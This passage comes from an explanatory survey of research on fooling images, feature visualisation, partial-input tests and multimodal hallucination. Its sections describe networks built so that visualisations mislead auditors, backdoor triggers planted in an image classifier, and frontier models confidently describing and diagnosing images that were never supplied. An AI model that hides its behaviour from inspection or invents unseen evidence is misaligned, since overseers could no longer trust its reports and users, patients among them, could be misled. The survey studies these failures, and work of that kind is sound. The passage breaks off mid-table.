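| Altered photographs, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row's training set, every dog might have the label "cat", so the visible content consistently points to the wrong answer. The networks trained on it still got 43.7% of CIFAR-10 photographs right. Guessing would get 10%, and a network that learned from the visible content would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The tiny alterations must have contained information that also holds for real photographs.

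Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Goh showing that when the new class is random, a little of the accuracy can come from robust features that leak into the alterations. Leakage is less of a concern for the last row, where robust features point to the wrong class. They also cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing that generalises. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and separates them from examples that use non-robust features. So real but unfamiliar features explain only some adversarial examples.

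Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs and didn't train networks on meaningless images, so extending their result to fooling images takes a further step. Both the non-robust-features explanation and the linear one predict that fooling images will transfer between networks, so transfer doesn't show which is correct, although it is sometimes cited as support for the first. Networks trained on the same data should find the same non-robust features, but if they all resemble the same linear classifier, they will also extrapolate in similar directions. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that when a deep network and a simple linear one both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Transfer is still good evidence that a response doesn't depend only on one network's random starting weights.

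*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the philosophical question of whether such features are artefacts, and whether people would use them to categorise things if they could see them. For someone probing a network, it matters more whether the network uses them on ordinary photographs, and Ilyas and colleagues' results suggest that networks often do.

### Can people guess the label?

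If fooling images contain features that people also associate with the class, people should be able to guess the labels a machine gave them. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, which reports eight experiments, most with about 200 online participants. They told participants that a machine had labeled some pictures in surprising ways and asked them to guess the labels. Several experiments used Nguyen and colleagues' images.

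Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data and calculated how often the average participant agreed, which gives a very different impression.

| Task | Chance | Participants above chance | Average agreement |
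|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned images: machine's label or a random one | 50% | 98% | 74.2% |
| Patterned images: machine's first or second choice | 50% | 91% | 61.6% |
| Patterned images: all 48 labels at once | 2.1% | 88% | 10.1% |
| Static: pick the image that matches a label | 12.5% | 81% | 29.0% |

With 48 labels, a participant needed to match the machine on only two of 48 images to count as above chance, and half of those who matched it on one image counted too. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of participants guessing blindfolded would count as above chance. Zhou and Firestone's measure is a fair way to show that there is some agreement, but a poor guide to how much. Across the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants agreed with the machine on even half of the images.

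Agreement also varied between images. A few looked like their label, such as a clearly recognisable "chain-link fence", but for 21 of the 48, agreement was at or below chance. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were using colours and simple shapes to rule out unlikely options, and ran five experiments of their own.

In the first experiment, participants chose between the machine's label and three wrong answers that shared an obvious visual feature with the image. AlexNet labelled one picture of a bright orange curve "volcano", so the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Participants chose the machine's label 28.5% of the time, against 25% for chance. When the wrong answers were random, other participants chose it 49.8% of the time. The network had been more than 99% confident in its label with all 999 alternatives available, but the visible colours and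 curves were not enough for people to reach the same answer.

In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues replaced each image with the least convincing of five that an evolutionary algorithm had produced for the same class. Participants then agreed with the network less often than expected by chance, though the network was just as confident. The researchers also used gradient ascent to make new images that looked like television static, and asked participants which of three matched a label. Agreement was at chance overall and was not significantly higher for any single image.

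An experiment by Dujmović and colleagues bears directly on whether networks share features that people lack. They selected 20 patterned images to which at least nine of ten ImageNet networks gave the same label. When people chose between that label and plausible alternatives, they agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance. The networks' agreement is unsurprising because the images were selected for it, but the experiment shows that many networks can give an image the same label when people see almost no clue to it.

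Zhou and Firestone's interpretation is more modest than their title suggests. They compare fooling images to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one. A classifier's output can't show that distinction, because the classifier has to pick a label from its list. This interpretation fits the patterned images fairly well, but not the gradient-made static, in which people found no resemblance.

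Neither set of experiments can establish which features a network uses to classify real photographs. A person who correctly guesses "baseball" has noticed the red stitching, but the network may have responded to something else in the same image. A network may also rely heavily on a feature in photographs that no person would guess.

### Images matched to a photograph inside the network

A fooling image only has to match a class at the network's output. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) imposed a much stricter requirement by using model metamers, inputs that produce nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen layer of a network. In human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as two mixtures of light that appear to be the same yellow.

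To make one, Feather and colleagues recorded a layer's activations for a photograph, then adjusted the pixels of a white noise image by gradient descent until it produced almost the same activations. They kept the result only if its activations matched the photograph's far more closely than those of random pairs of training images match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph. Each layer in these networks depends only on the ones before it, so once one layer matches, all later ones do too.

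People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could recognise metamers from early layers, which mostly looked like the original photographs. Recognition fell with depth and was close to chance for the last layers of ten standard vision networks, where many metamers looked like noise. Two networks that recognised spoken words gave similar results with sounds. Late-layer metamers were still hard to recognise when networks were trained without labels or trained to rely less on texture. Adversarial training, in which a network learns to label adversarial examples correctly, made the metamers considerably more recognisable, though still less so than photographs.

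These results show what a network ignores. If a photograph of a dog and a noise-like image produce the same activations at a late layer, the network has discarded every difference between them by that point. It has to discard some differences, such as lighting, to recognize dogs in different photographs. But people would not see a dog in the noise, so the network has also learned to ignore differences that matter to us.

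Feather and colleagues next showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The others generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. Metamers that people found hard to recognise were also hard for other networks, and the correlation was strong. These blind spots are therefore specific to a single network, and the task doesn't require them, because other networks learned it without them. People might have individual blind spots too, which nobody can currently test in the same way. But Feather and colleagues point out that changes to training and architecture reduced the blind spots in networks, so a recognition system doesn't need to have them to this extent. *MAME*, a later method, uses people's judgements in the search for metamers.

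Fooling images transferred better, with two AlexNets agreeing on 64.4% of them, and the way the images were made probably accounts for much of the difference. A pattern-generating network can only draw fairly simple shapes and colours, which several networks are likely to have learned to detect. A search that starts from white noise and can change every pixel can exploit quirks of one network. Consistent with this, Feather and colleagues found that favouring smooth images during the search made metamers easier for people to recognise. Anyone who wants to interpret an optimised image should therefore test it on a separately trained network first.

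Metamers also limit what matching activations can prove. From the chosen layer onwards, the network processes the noise and the photograph almost identically, but in earlier layers the activations generally differ, as they did for Borji and Lin's noise images. A researcher who looked only at the late layers might wrongly conclude that the network had detected the same things in both inputs.

### Fooling images in 2025 and 2026

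*SPOOF* (2025) showed that classifiers can still be fooled, using a much simpler search than Nguyen and colleagues did. The search makes small changes to pixels, keeps those that raise confidence, and needs no access to the weights. It consistently produced high-confidence fooling images across several classifiers, and these images have almost no active pixels. The simplest version of the extrapolation account, in which larger inputs get more confidence, doesn't easily explain this result, because a nearly empty image is not a large input. It is also hard to see how so few pixels could depict much of an object. Later experiments with small subsets of pixels from real photographs address this question.

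*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reverses the usual attack by degrading a real image as much as possible while the classifier keeps its original answer. It uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, to estimate how recognisable the results are. With the strongest changes, the original classifiers still classified every image correctly, while CLIP's accuracy fell to 24% on CIFAR-10 and 33% on ImageNet images, where guessing would get 10%.

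Random noise of the same strength is a more informative comparison. On ImageNet, CLIP recognised 61% of images with random noise but only 33% of the degraded ones, so the search had destroyed more of what CLIP uses than random noise did. On CIFAR-10 the order was reversed. At a moderate strength, CLIP recognised 66% of the degraded images and 17% of the noisy ones. The ImageNet classifier was ResNet-152, a 2015 design, and CLIP is only a stand-in for human observers, so the experiment is better evidence about standard image classifiers than about the newest multimodal models.

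## 2017 to 2024: optimised pictures of what a unit detects, and evidence that they can mislead

Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that a classifier would confidently put in a chosen class. The same method can search for images that strongly excite a single unit inside a network, which may be one neuron or one channel (a filter applied at every position in the image). Erhan and colleagues introduced this use in 2009, and from 2017 researchers widely used the resulting pictures as guides to what each unit detects. The technique, called feature visualisation, relies on a form of the bridging assumption, namely that whatever excites a unit most in an artificial image also excites it in photographs.

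### From noise to a picture

Let f(x) be the unit's activation for an image x. The researcher starts with random noise and raises f by gradient ascent, as Nguyen and colleagues did with a classifier's confidence. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes each step as

x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

where η is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed, and the search stops after a set number of steps. For a linear unit with weights (2, 1, 0, −2), the gradient is (2, 1, 0, −2) whatever the image, so the picture grows into a copy of the weights. In a deep network the gradient changes along with the image, and nothing guarantees such a tidy result.

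Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found that an unconstrained search mostly produces fine, high-contrast patterns that excite the unit but look like noise. They consider these patterns closely related to adversarial examples. The patterns seem to arise partly because layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring activations send uneven gradients back to the pixels. Researchers get legible pictures by constraining the search, but every constraint adds an assumption about what features look like.

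| Constraint | Procedure | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Blur the image, or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels | Fine detail is mostly noise |
| Robustness | Shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step | Real features survive small movements |
| Learned prior | Search only among images that a separate image generator can produce | The generator can draw whatever the unit detects |

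These assumptions can be wrong. Olah and colleagues point out that smoothing also suppresses real edges, and that with a generator it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study. For most of their pictures, they ran 2,560 optimisation steps with random shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees. They also represented the image as a sum of waves, scaled so that fine detail built up more slowly.

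### Pictures as hypotheses

Google Research's announcement of this work, *Feature Visualization* (2017), interpreted the pictures as showing how GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1) builds up its understanding of an image, from edges in early layers to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects in later ones. Olah and colleagues also argued that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely accompany them. Dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two a unit detects. An optimised picture needs to contain only the part that raises the activation.

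A single optimised picture can give the wrong impression of what a unit detects. One unit's picture had eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. When several pictures were optimised together, with a reward for differing from each other, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit detected fur texture instead. The photographs that strongly activated the unit broadly fitted this guess, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. Another unit fitted no single description, because it responded to cats, foxes and cars.

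The best defence of the method is that a picture suggests a hypothesis, which natural images can then test. Olah and colleagues, who favoured the method, wrote that visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) acknowledged that the earlier work had not shown how units connect to what the network does in practice. *Probing the Probes* (2025) still uses the method in this way. It makes pictures for combinations of units that represent concepts such as "car" and "cat", and finds the pictures consistent with natural examples. A misleading picture does little harm if someone tests the hypothesis on photographs, but they may never think to test for a feature that the picture left out.

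### Networks built to show the wrong picture

Geirhos and colleagues showed that a unit's picture can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. They started with a GoogLeNet unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They then added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a feature visualisation. Three more ReLU units combine these signals:

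B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The constant k is larger than any activation of the donut unit D or the feather unit F. Suppose k = 100, D = 3 and F = 8. For a photograph, E = 1, so B = max(0, −97) = 0 and C = 8, and unit A copies F. During a visualisation, E = 0, so B = 3 and C = max(0, −92) = 0, and A copies D. The gradient then flows only through D, so the search produces pictures of donuts, even though A detects feathers whenever the input is a photograph.

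This works because E can easily tell optimised images from photographs, which they don't resemble at any stage of the search. E did so with 99.49% accuracy. When Geirhos and colleagues put such a circuit on every unit in the last layer, they could swap the units' pictures around at will, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also made a unit's visualisation resemble the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter that contained a fixed image.

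A second construction, which needs no classifier, adds to each unit in a ResNet-50 a term with a large negative bias that keeps it at zero for natural images. Optimised images usually produce activations high enough to switch the term on, and it then steers the rest of the optimisation. All 512 units in one layer gave nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy didn't change. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) gets a similar effect by training the network further. It steered the picture for the "wolf spider" output towards a Dalmatian in a ResNet-50 that still classified 75.13% of test images correctly.

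Geirhos and colleagues accept that an auditor who knew about a particular trick could probably detect it, and most developers have no reason to use one. The constructions matter more because they prove that a network's normal behaviour on photographs doesn't determine what the search will find.

### How little a maximum guarantees

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what even a perfect visualisation can guarantee. Suppose a user receives the images that excite a unit most and least, along with their activations, and has to predict the unit's activation for some other image. A guess halfway between the two known activations is never wrong by more than half the range between them. No rule for reading visualisations can guarantee a smaller error. For any such rule and any unit, there is a unit with exactly the same visualisation on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range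 for some image.

An example with two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, shows why. One unit outputs x₁, the brightness of the first pixel. Another outputs 1 − x₂, where x₂ is the brightness of the second. An image with the first pixel fully bright and the second fully dark gives both units their maximum of 1, and the reverse gives both their minimum of 0. A search could therefore return the same two pictures for both units, without revealing which pixel either one uses. But if both pixels are fully bright, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

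The half-range result applies to neural networks in general, networks trained to minimise average error, functions made of linear pieces, and functions that only rise or only fall. For convex functions, which curve upwards like a bowl, the unavoidable error is at least a quarter of the range. Among the classes that Geirhos and colleagues examined, the method is fully reliable only for constant functions and straight-line functions of a single number. The method can also help if the user knows that the activation changes very slowly from one image to another.

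The theorem describes the worst case, for a user who knows only the extremes. It doesn't establish how often ordinary training produces misleading units, a question Geirhos and colleagues leave open. They also note that the failure for linear units depends on the limits on pixel values. Without those limits, or with a suitable penalty in the search, the best picture could reveal the unit's weights, so constraining the search doesn't always distort the result.

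There is some preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier to interpret. Across 84 units, people did better on those where the gradient changed direction less at the start of the search (correlation −0.36). How far the whole search strayed from a straight line was not significantly related to their performance.

### Do the pictures help people predict a unit's response?

Experiments with people give a better idea of how useful the pictures are for ordinary units. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants reference images for a GoogLeNet unit, which were either pictures made with Olah and colleagues' method or photographs that excited the unit. Participants then saw two photographs and had to pick the one that excited the unit strongly over the one that hardly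 did.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested the claim that optimised pictures isolate what causes a unit to activate. The researchers took a photograph that excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more, so recognising the photograph's general subject wasn't enough. The experiment involved 323 crowdworkers and more than 12,000 trials.

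| References | Which photograph? | Which covered copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised pictures | 82% | 67% |
| Natural images | 92% | 66% to 67% |
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |

Guessing would give 50% in both tasks, so the 82% is good evidence that the pictures contain real information about how units respond to photographs. However, participants did better with ordinary photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. With only one reference image, accuracy was 65% for optimised pictures and 73% for photographs. People who knew about these networks did no better than others, and choosing units with especially clear pictures made no significant difference.

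Borowski and colleagues' task favours photographs somewhat, because participants can match one photograph to another. It is still a reasonable test, because the method is meant to predict responses to natural images. Zimmermann and colleagues' result is more damaging to the argument about causes. If optimised pictures separated eyes from faces better than photographs do, they should have given participants a clear advantage when a square covered one or the other, but they did not.

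### Looking for planted triggers

In those experiments, the researchers knew how strongly each unit responded but not which feature it detected. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) created cases with a known answer by planting 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50 (*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*). Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label an image "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as jaguar print. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which might make the network label a photograph "cicada".

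They then applied nine methods that generate or assemble images meant to reveal the triggers, and asked 1,000 people to identify the triggers from eight options. With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No method helped people find the style triggers, and pictures of internal units were less useful than pictures of the output unit for the target class.

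Feature visualisation did very badly or fairly well depending on how the search represented the image. It showed no convincing success with Olah and colleagues' sum of waves. With pattern-generating networks like those Nguyen and colleagues used, its pictures of the target output were among the best from the nine methods. The network and target were the same each time, so what the picture revealed about the trigger depended heavily on an assumption the researcher had chosen. Casper and colleagues recommend using several methods together, since each favours different kinds of image.

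A follow-up paper, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), reports a new record on this benchmark and describes attempts to find four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries found all four. One trained an image generator to make patches that caused the wrong label when pasted into photographs. The other, TextCAVs, made no pictures but measured the network's sensitivity to a list of words and looked for those to which a clean network was much less sensitive.

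Prototype Generation, an entry closer to ordinary feature visualisation, found three triggers. Its developers noticed that simply maximising a class's logit tended to produce images of the class's stronger, natural features, which obscured the triggers. For example, a "drum" output that also responds to carrots may reach its maximum on an image full of drums. Changing what the search maximised reduced the problem but did not remove it.

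Style triggers remained hard to find in the competition. Casper and colleagues had already warned that planted triggers may be easier to find than real faults, because training on poisoned examples tends to create a strong association. A method that succeeds on the benchmark may therefore miss weaker features that nobody planted.

### Comparing internal processing with that of real inputs

The most general check from this research compares activations, so nobody has to interpret a picture. Geirhos and colleagues fed visualisations of ten GoogLeNet classes back into the unmodified network and recorded the activations in every layer. They compared these with the activations for photographs of the same class using Spearman correlation, which measures how similar the order of the units is when they are ranked by activation for each input. They scaled the result so that 1 is the average similarity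 between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average similarity between photographs of different classes.

The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where a cat visualisation was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. It rose only in the last third. Some of that rise is expected, as with Borji and Lin's noise images, because the search had optimised the pictures for a high score at the output.

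Any unfamiliar image might fail this comparison, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated it with two other collections of photographs, one of which contained only objects outside the network's 1,000 classes. Photographs of the same class from these collections still resembled each other more than visualisations resembled ordinary photographs, except in the last few layers. This rules out a mild change of dataset as the explanation. But every image in the control was a photograph, so a recognisable drawing of a cat might fail too. The low scores are strong evidence that this network processes visualisations differently from photographs, but they don't prove that each visualisation depicts the wrong feature. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisation to explore a network, but not to confirm a claim about it.

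Newer methods try to make the network process the optimised image more like a natural one. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of real reference images, instead of maximising a unit's activation. When shown pictures of ImageNet classes, the ResNet-50 that had guided the search gave the intended label to 99.9% of VITAL's, 29.4% of those from *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) and 21.3% of those made with Olah and colleagues' method. The older methods can fail even on the network that guided the search because raising one class's logit doesn't stop another's from rising further. In a study with 58 people, participants also found VITAL's pictures easier to understand.

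VITAL's pictures should do well on a layer-by-layer comparison, but a good result would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the method copies statistics from real images in some of the same layers. Görgün and colleagues try to exclude irrelevant background by weighting each activation by its estimated contribution to the target unit. If those estimates are wrong, the picture may include whatever usually accompanies the feature, which optimisation was supposed to prevent.

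Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar gap in their own check. A unit that has learned to use grass as a shortcut for cows may detect only the grass, while its visualisation shows a realistic cow in a field. The network could process that picture just like a photograph, so the picture would pass the check. Only a test on real photographs with the cow removed would reveal the error.

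## 2018 to 2026: inputs with the meaningful part removed

Removing the cow from a photograph is one version of a test that researchers have also run on text and medical scans. They remove whatever a person would need to answer and check whether a model still answers correctly. If the model is right much more often than chance, something in what remains must predict the answer.

Researchers run this test in two ways. They can train a new model on inputs with the meaningful part removed, which is called a partial-input baseline and measures how well the rest of the input predicts the correct answer. They can also test a model trained on complete inputs on these partial ones, but then the result also depends on how that model extrapolates.

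### Hypotheses without their premises

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then the hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, which nobody could know from the hypothesis alone.

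In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses from SNLI, a large collection of premise-hypothesis pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the pairs correctly, while always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) gave a neural network only the hypotheses from ten datasets. On six of them, it did better than always choosing the most common label.

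| Dataset | Hypothesis only | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | 50.0% | 50.0% |

On SPR, the network that never saw a premise also beat the best published result, 80.6%.

The clues in SNLI came from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote it. They saw an image caption and had to write one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory hypothesis. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, so it became a sign of contradiction, as did "nobody" and "cat" (many captions were about dogs). Entailed hypotheses often contained "animal" or "outdoors", which generalise from a specific caption. Neutral ones tended to be longer, because workers added a reason or purpose that the caption did not mention.

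A model may sometimes have a legitimate basis for predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. Poliak and colleagues point out that it can use background knowledge about the world. For example, a hypothesis that correctly states the number of human chromosomes is true whatever the premise is. But background knowledge doesn't explain why the word "cat" in a hypothesis helps a model predict the label.

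Gururangan and colleagues then argued that the leading models of the time relied heavily on these clues. They divided the test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap fits their conclusion, but 72.7% is high for examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, so the model was probably also making substantial use of the premise.

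### Reducing a question to a fragment

Input reduction starts from a complete input and an ordinary trained model. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define the importance of a word as the confidence the model loses without it:

importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

where f(y | x) is the probability the model gives to its original answer y. The algorithm deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of those that remain, and repeats until any further deletion would change the answer. To save time, the researchers estimated importance from the gradient. They also used a beam search, which follows several possible deletions at once, to find the shortest fragments.

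One example comes from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. According to the passage, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The model's answer remained "Stanford University" throughout. The model gives separate confidences for the first and last words of its answer.

| Question | Confidence (start, end) |
|---|---|
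| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 |

The algorithm removed "Broncos" first, which made it impossible to tell which team the question was about. This step is better evidence about normal use than the later ones because the shortened question is still close to a real one. The model's confidence barely changed, so the team's name contributed little to its answer. Perhaps the model was matching "practice" in the question to "practiced" in the passage. By the last step, the input resembles nothing in training, and the response may be mostly extrapolation.

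The algorithm often cut the text to one or two words. Average confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI, and rose on VQA, a set of questions about images. To see whether the fragments meant anything to people, Feng and colleagues showed crowd workers either the full or the reduced version of 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. The model gave the right answer to both versions because the reduction preserved its answer.

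| Task | People, full input | People, reduced input |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (word overlap, F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% |

Other workers compared each fragment with one of the same length made by deleting words at random, and did not consistently prefer either.

Feng and colleagues blame poor estimates of uncertainty. Training never taught the models to lower their confidence when a question stops making sense, so confidence stays high for much the same reason that it does on static. As a remedy, they trained the models further to spread their probability more evenly on reduced inputs. Accuracy on SQuAD went from 77.4% to 78.0%, while the average reduced question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. On the other two tasks, accuracy also stayed about the same and the reduced inputs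 became somewhat longer. The model's accuracy therefore did not depend on its tendency to answer two-word questions confidently.

### A twentieth of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, did something similar to photographs. They looked for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels S for which

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

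Here x_S is the image with every pixel outside S replaced by the dataset's average value, f_c is the network's confidence in its original class, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. The search masks the pixel whose removal reduces confidence least, then repeats with the remaining pixels. ImageNet photographs have too many pixels to test one by one, so for them the search uses gradients to choose batches of pixels to remove.

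For CIFAR-10 networks at a threshold of 99%, the average subset was under 5% of the image, or about 50 of its 1,024 pixels. For an ImageNet classifier at 90%, it was 9.1%. The pixels often lay outside the object. In a photograph of a pizza they followed the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation: a classifier finds strong evidence for a class where people see nothing relevant.

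They then kept the 5% of each CIFAR-10 test image that survived the search longest, and compared networks with four human participants.

| Classifier | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |
| People | about 94% | 19.2% | not tested |

One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18's accuracy on them was only 25.8%. This suggests that much of the response was specific to one network, as with Feather and colleagues' metamers.

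Carter and colleagues argue that the subsets nevertheless contain genuine statistical patterns, because networks trained from scratch on the selected pixels did almost as well as networks trained on full images. A new ResNet20 reached 92.49%, against 92.52% for one trained on full images. The closeness of these results is a little suspicious, because the first network saw the whole image and chose pixels that supported its own prediction. A new network may therefore have learned to infer that prediction from the arrangement of the pixels. Pixels chosen at random can't pass on a prediction this way. Networks trained on a random 5% of each image reached 50% to 54%, about five times chance, so scattered pixels do carry plenty of information about the class, though much less than the 92.49% result implies.

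Subsets from real images that a network misclassified were also consistently smaller than those from images it classified correctly. This was true even though the network was less confident on the misclassified images, which would normally make the subsets larger. This is some evidence that the fragments reflect a weakness in normal use, but it is indirect because the measurement still comes from masked images.

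### Sufficient is not the same as used

Suppose a network answers "cow" whenever it detects either a cow or grass. It will still answer "cow" if only the cow or only the grass is removed, so neither test shows how much weight it puts on grass when both are present. A partial-input baseline gives even less direct evidence about the network being studied, because it uses a different model, trained on the hypothesis alone.

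Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person from examples that allow cheating. Someone who never sees the premises has to cheat, but someone who sees the full examples may still learn the task properly. To find out whether models trained on full examples had cheated, they picked examples whose labels a simpler model could predict from the hypothesis alone or from word counts, then rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. In one example, they changed the premise from a girl walking an ox through a green field to a girl riding an ox across the Sahara, so the correct label for "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" changed from contradiction to entailment.

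The language model RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary SNLI pairs, gave the new label for 76% to 90% of the edited SNLI examples in five of the six types of label change. When the label changed from neutral to entailment, it did so for only 42%. A word-counting model that saw both sentences scored 16% overall. RoBERTa was clearly using the premise most of the time, although the 42% suggests that clues in a neutral-sounding hypothesis could still outweigh it.

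Rewriting premises by hand is slow, so Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues swap in a premise from another example in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023). If "The dog barked" replaces the premise of a hypothesis about some men, a model that reads both sentences should switch to "neutral". They count how often this happens among examples the model first labeled entailment or contradiction. They reject the simpler test of leaving the premise blank, because a model that keeps its answer may be ignoring premises or may be reacting to a blank so unlike its training data.

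Across ten datasets, Elazar and colleagues found that models' reliance on one part of the input depended mainly on the dataset, and that models did not always exploit an available correlation. GPT-3 became less attentive as the prompt included more worked examples, even as its accuracy rose. Swapping part of the input is a better test than blanking it, but it is still an easy test, since a model that only detected when two sentences shared no words would pass.

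A weak partial-input baseline also doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this by adding one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and one to the hypothesis (B, D or F).

| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
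| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every code word appears equally often with all three labels, so a model learns nothing from the code word if it is given only one of the sentences, but if it is given both, it can get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

They found a milder version in SNLI itself. A model scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise, which cut its errors by 15%. In one example that the first model got wrong, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra noun was "camera". Children near cameras in SNLI are usually smiling, so the model that saw the noun correctly chose contradiction. A full model can use this kind of shortcut, but a hypothesis-only baseline can't detect it.

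*Auditing Failure Attribution*, an October 2026 paper about models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong, repeats the distinction, noting that a successful partial-input baseline shows only that a cue exists. Its own test moves a cue within the record of the agent's work and leaves the error where it was. If the judge's answer moves too, the cue must be responsible for the change.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

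The problem is easier to see in multimodal models, because an experimenter can ask about an image without supplying it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 such questions, in 20 categories, to versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude released in 2025. On average, each model confidently described visual details over 60% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro gave the text of a Texas licence plate. Asked about a tissue slide, GPT-5 identified the tissue as kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

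In another test, Gemini-3-Pro had to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" was one of the most common answers, but the model diagnosed diseases more often overall, including some that would need urgent treatment, such as heart attack and melanoma. The prompt stated that one image was attached, so the test is a fair simulation of a failed upload but a poor guide to how often a model would invent a disease without that cue.

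These answers were right surprisingly often. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks and found that, without the images, each model kept on average 70% to 80% of its normal accuracy. The figures below are calculated from the exact counts they give for three of the models on three of the benchmarks.

| Accuracy without / with images | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
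| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% / 61.5% | 44.9% / 63.5% | 32.1% / 68.8% |
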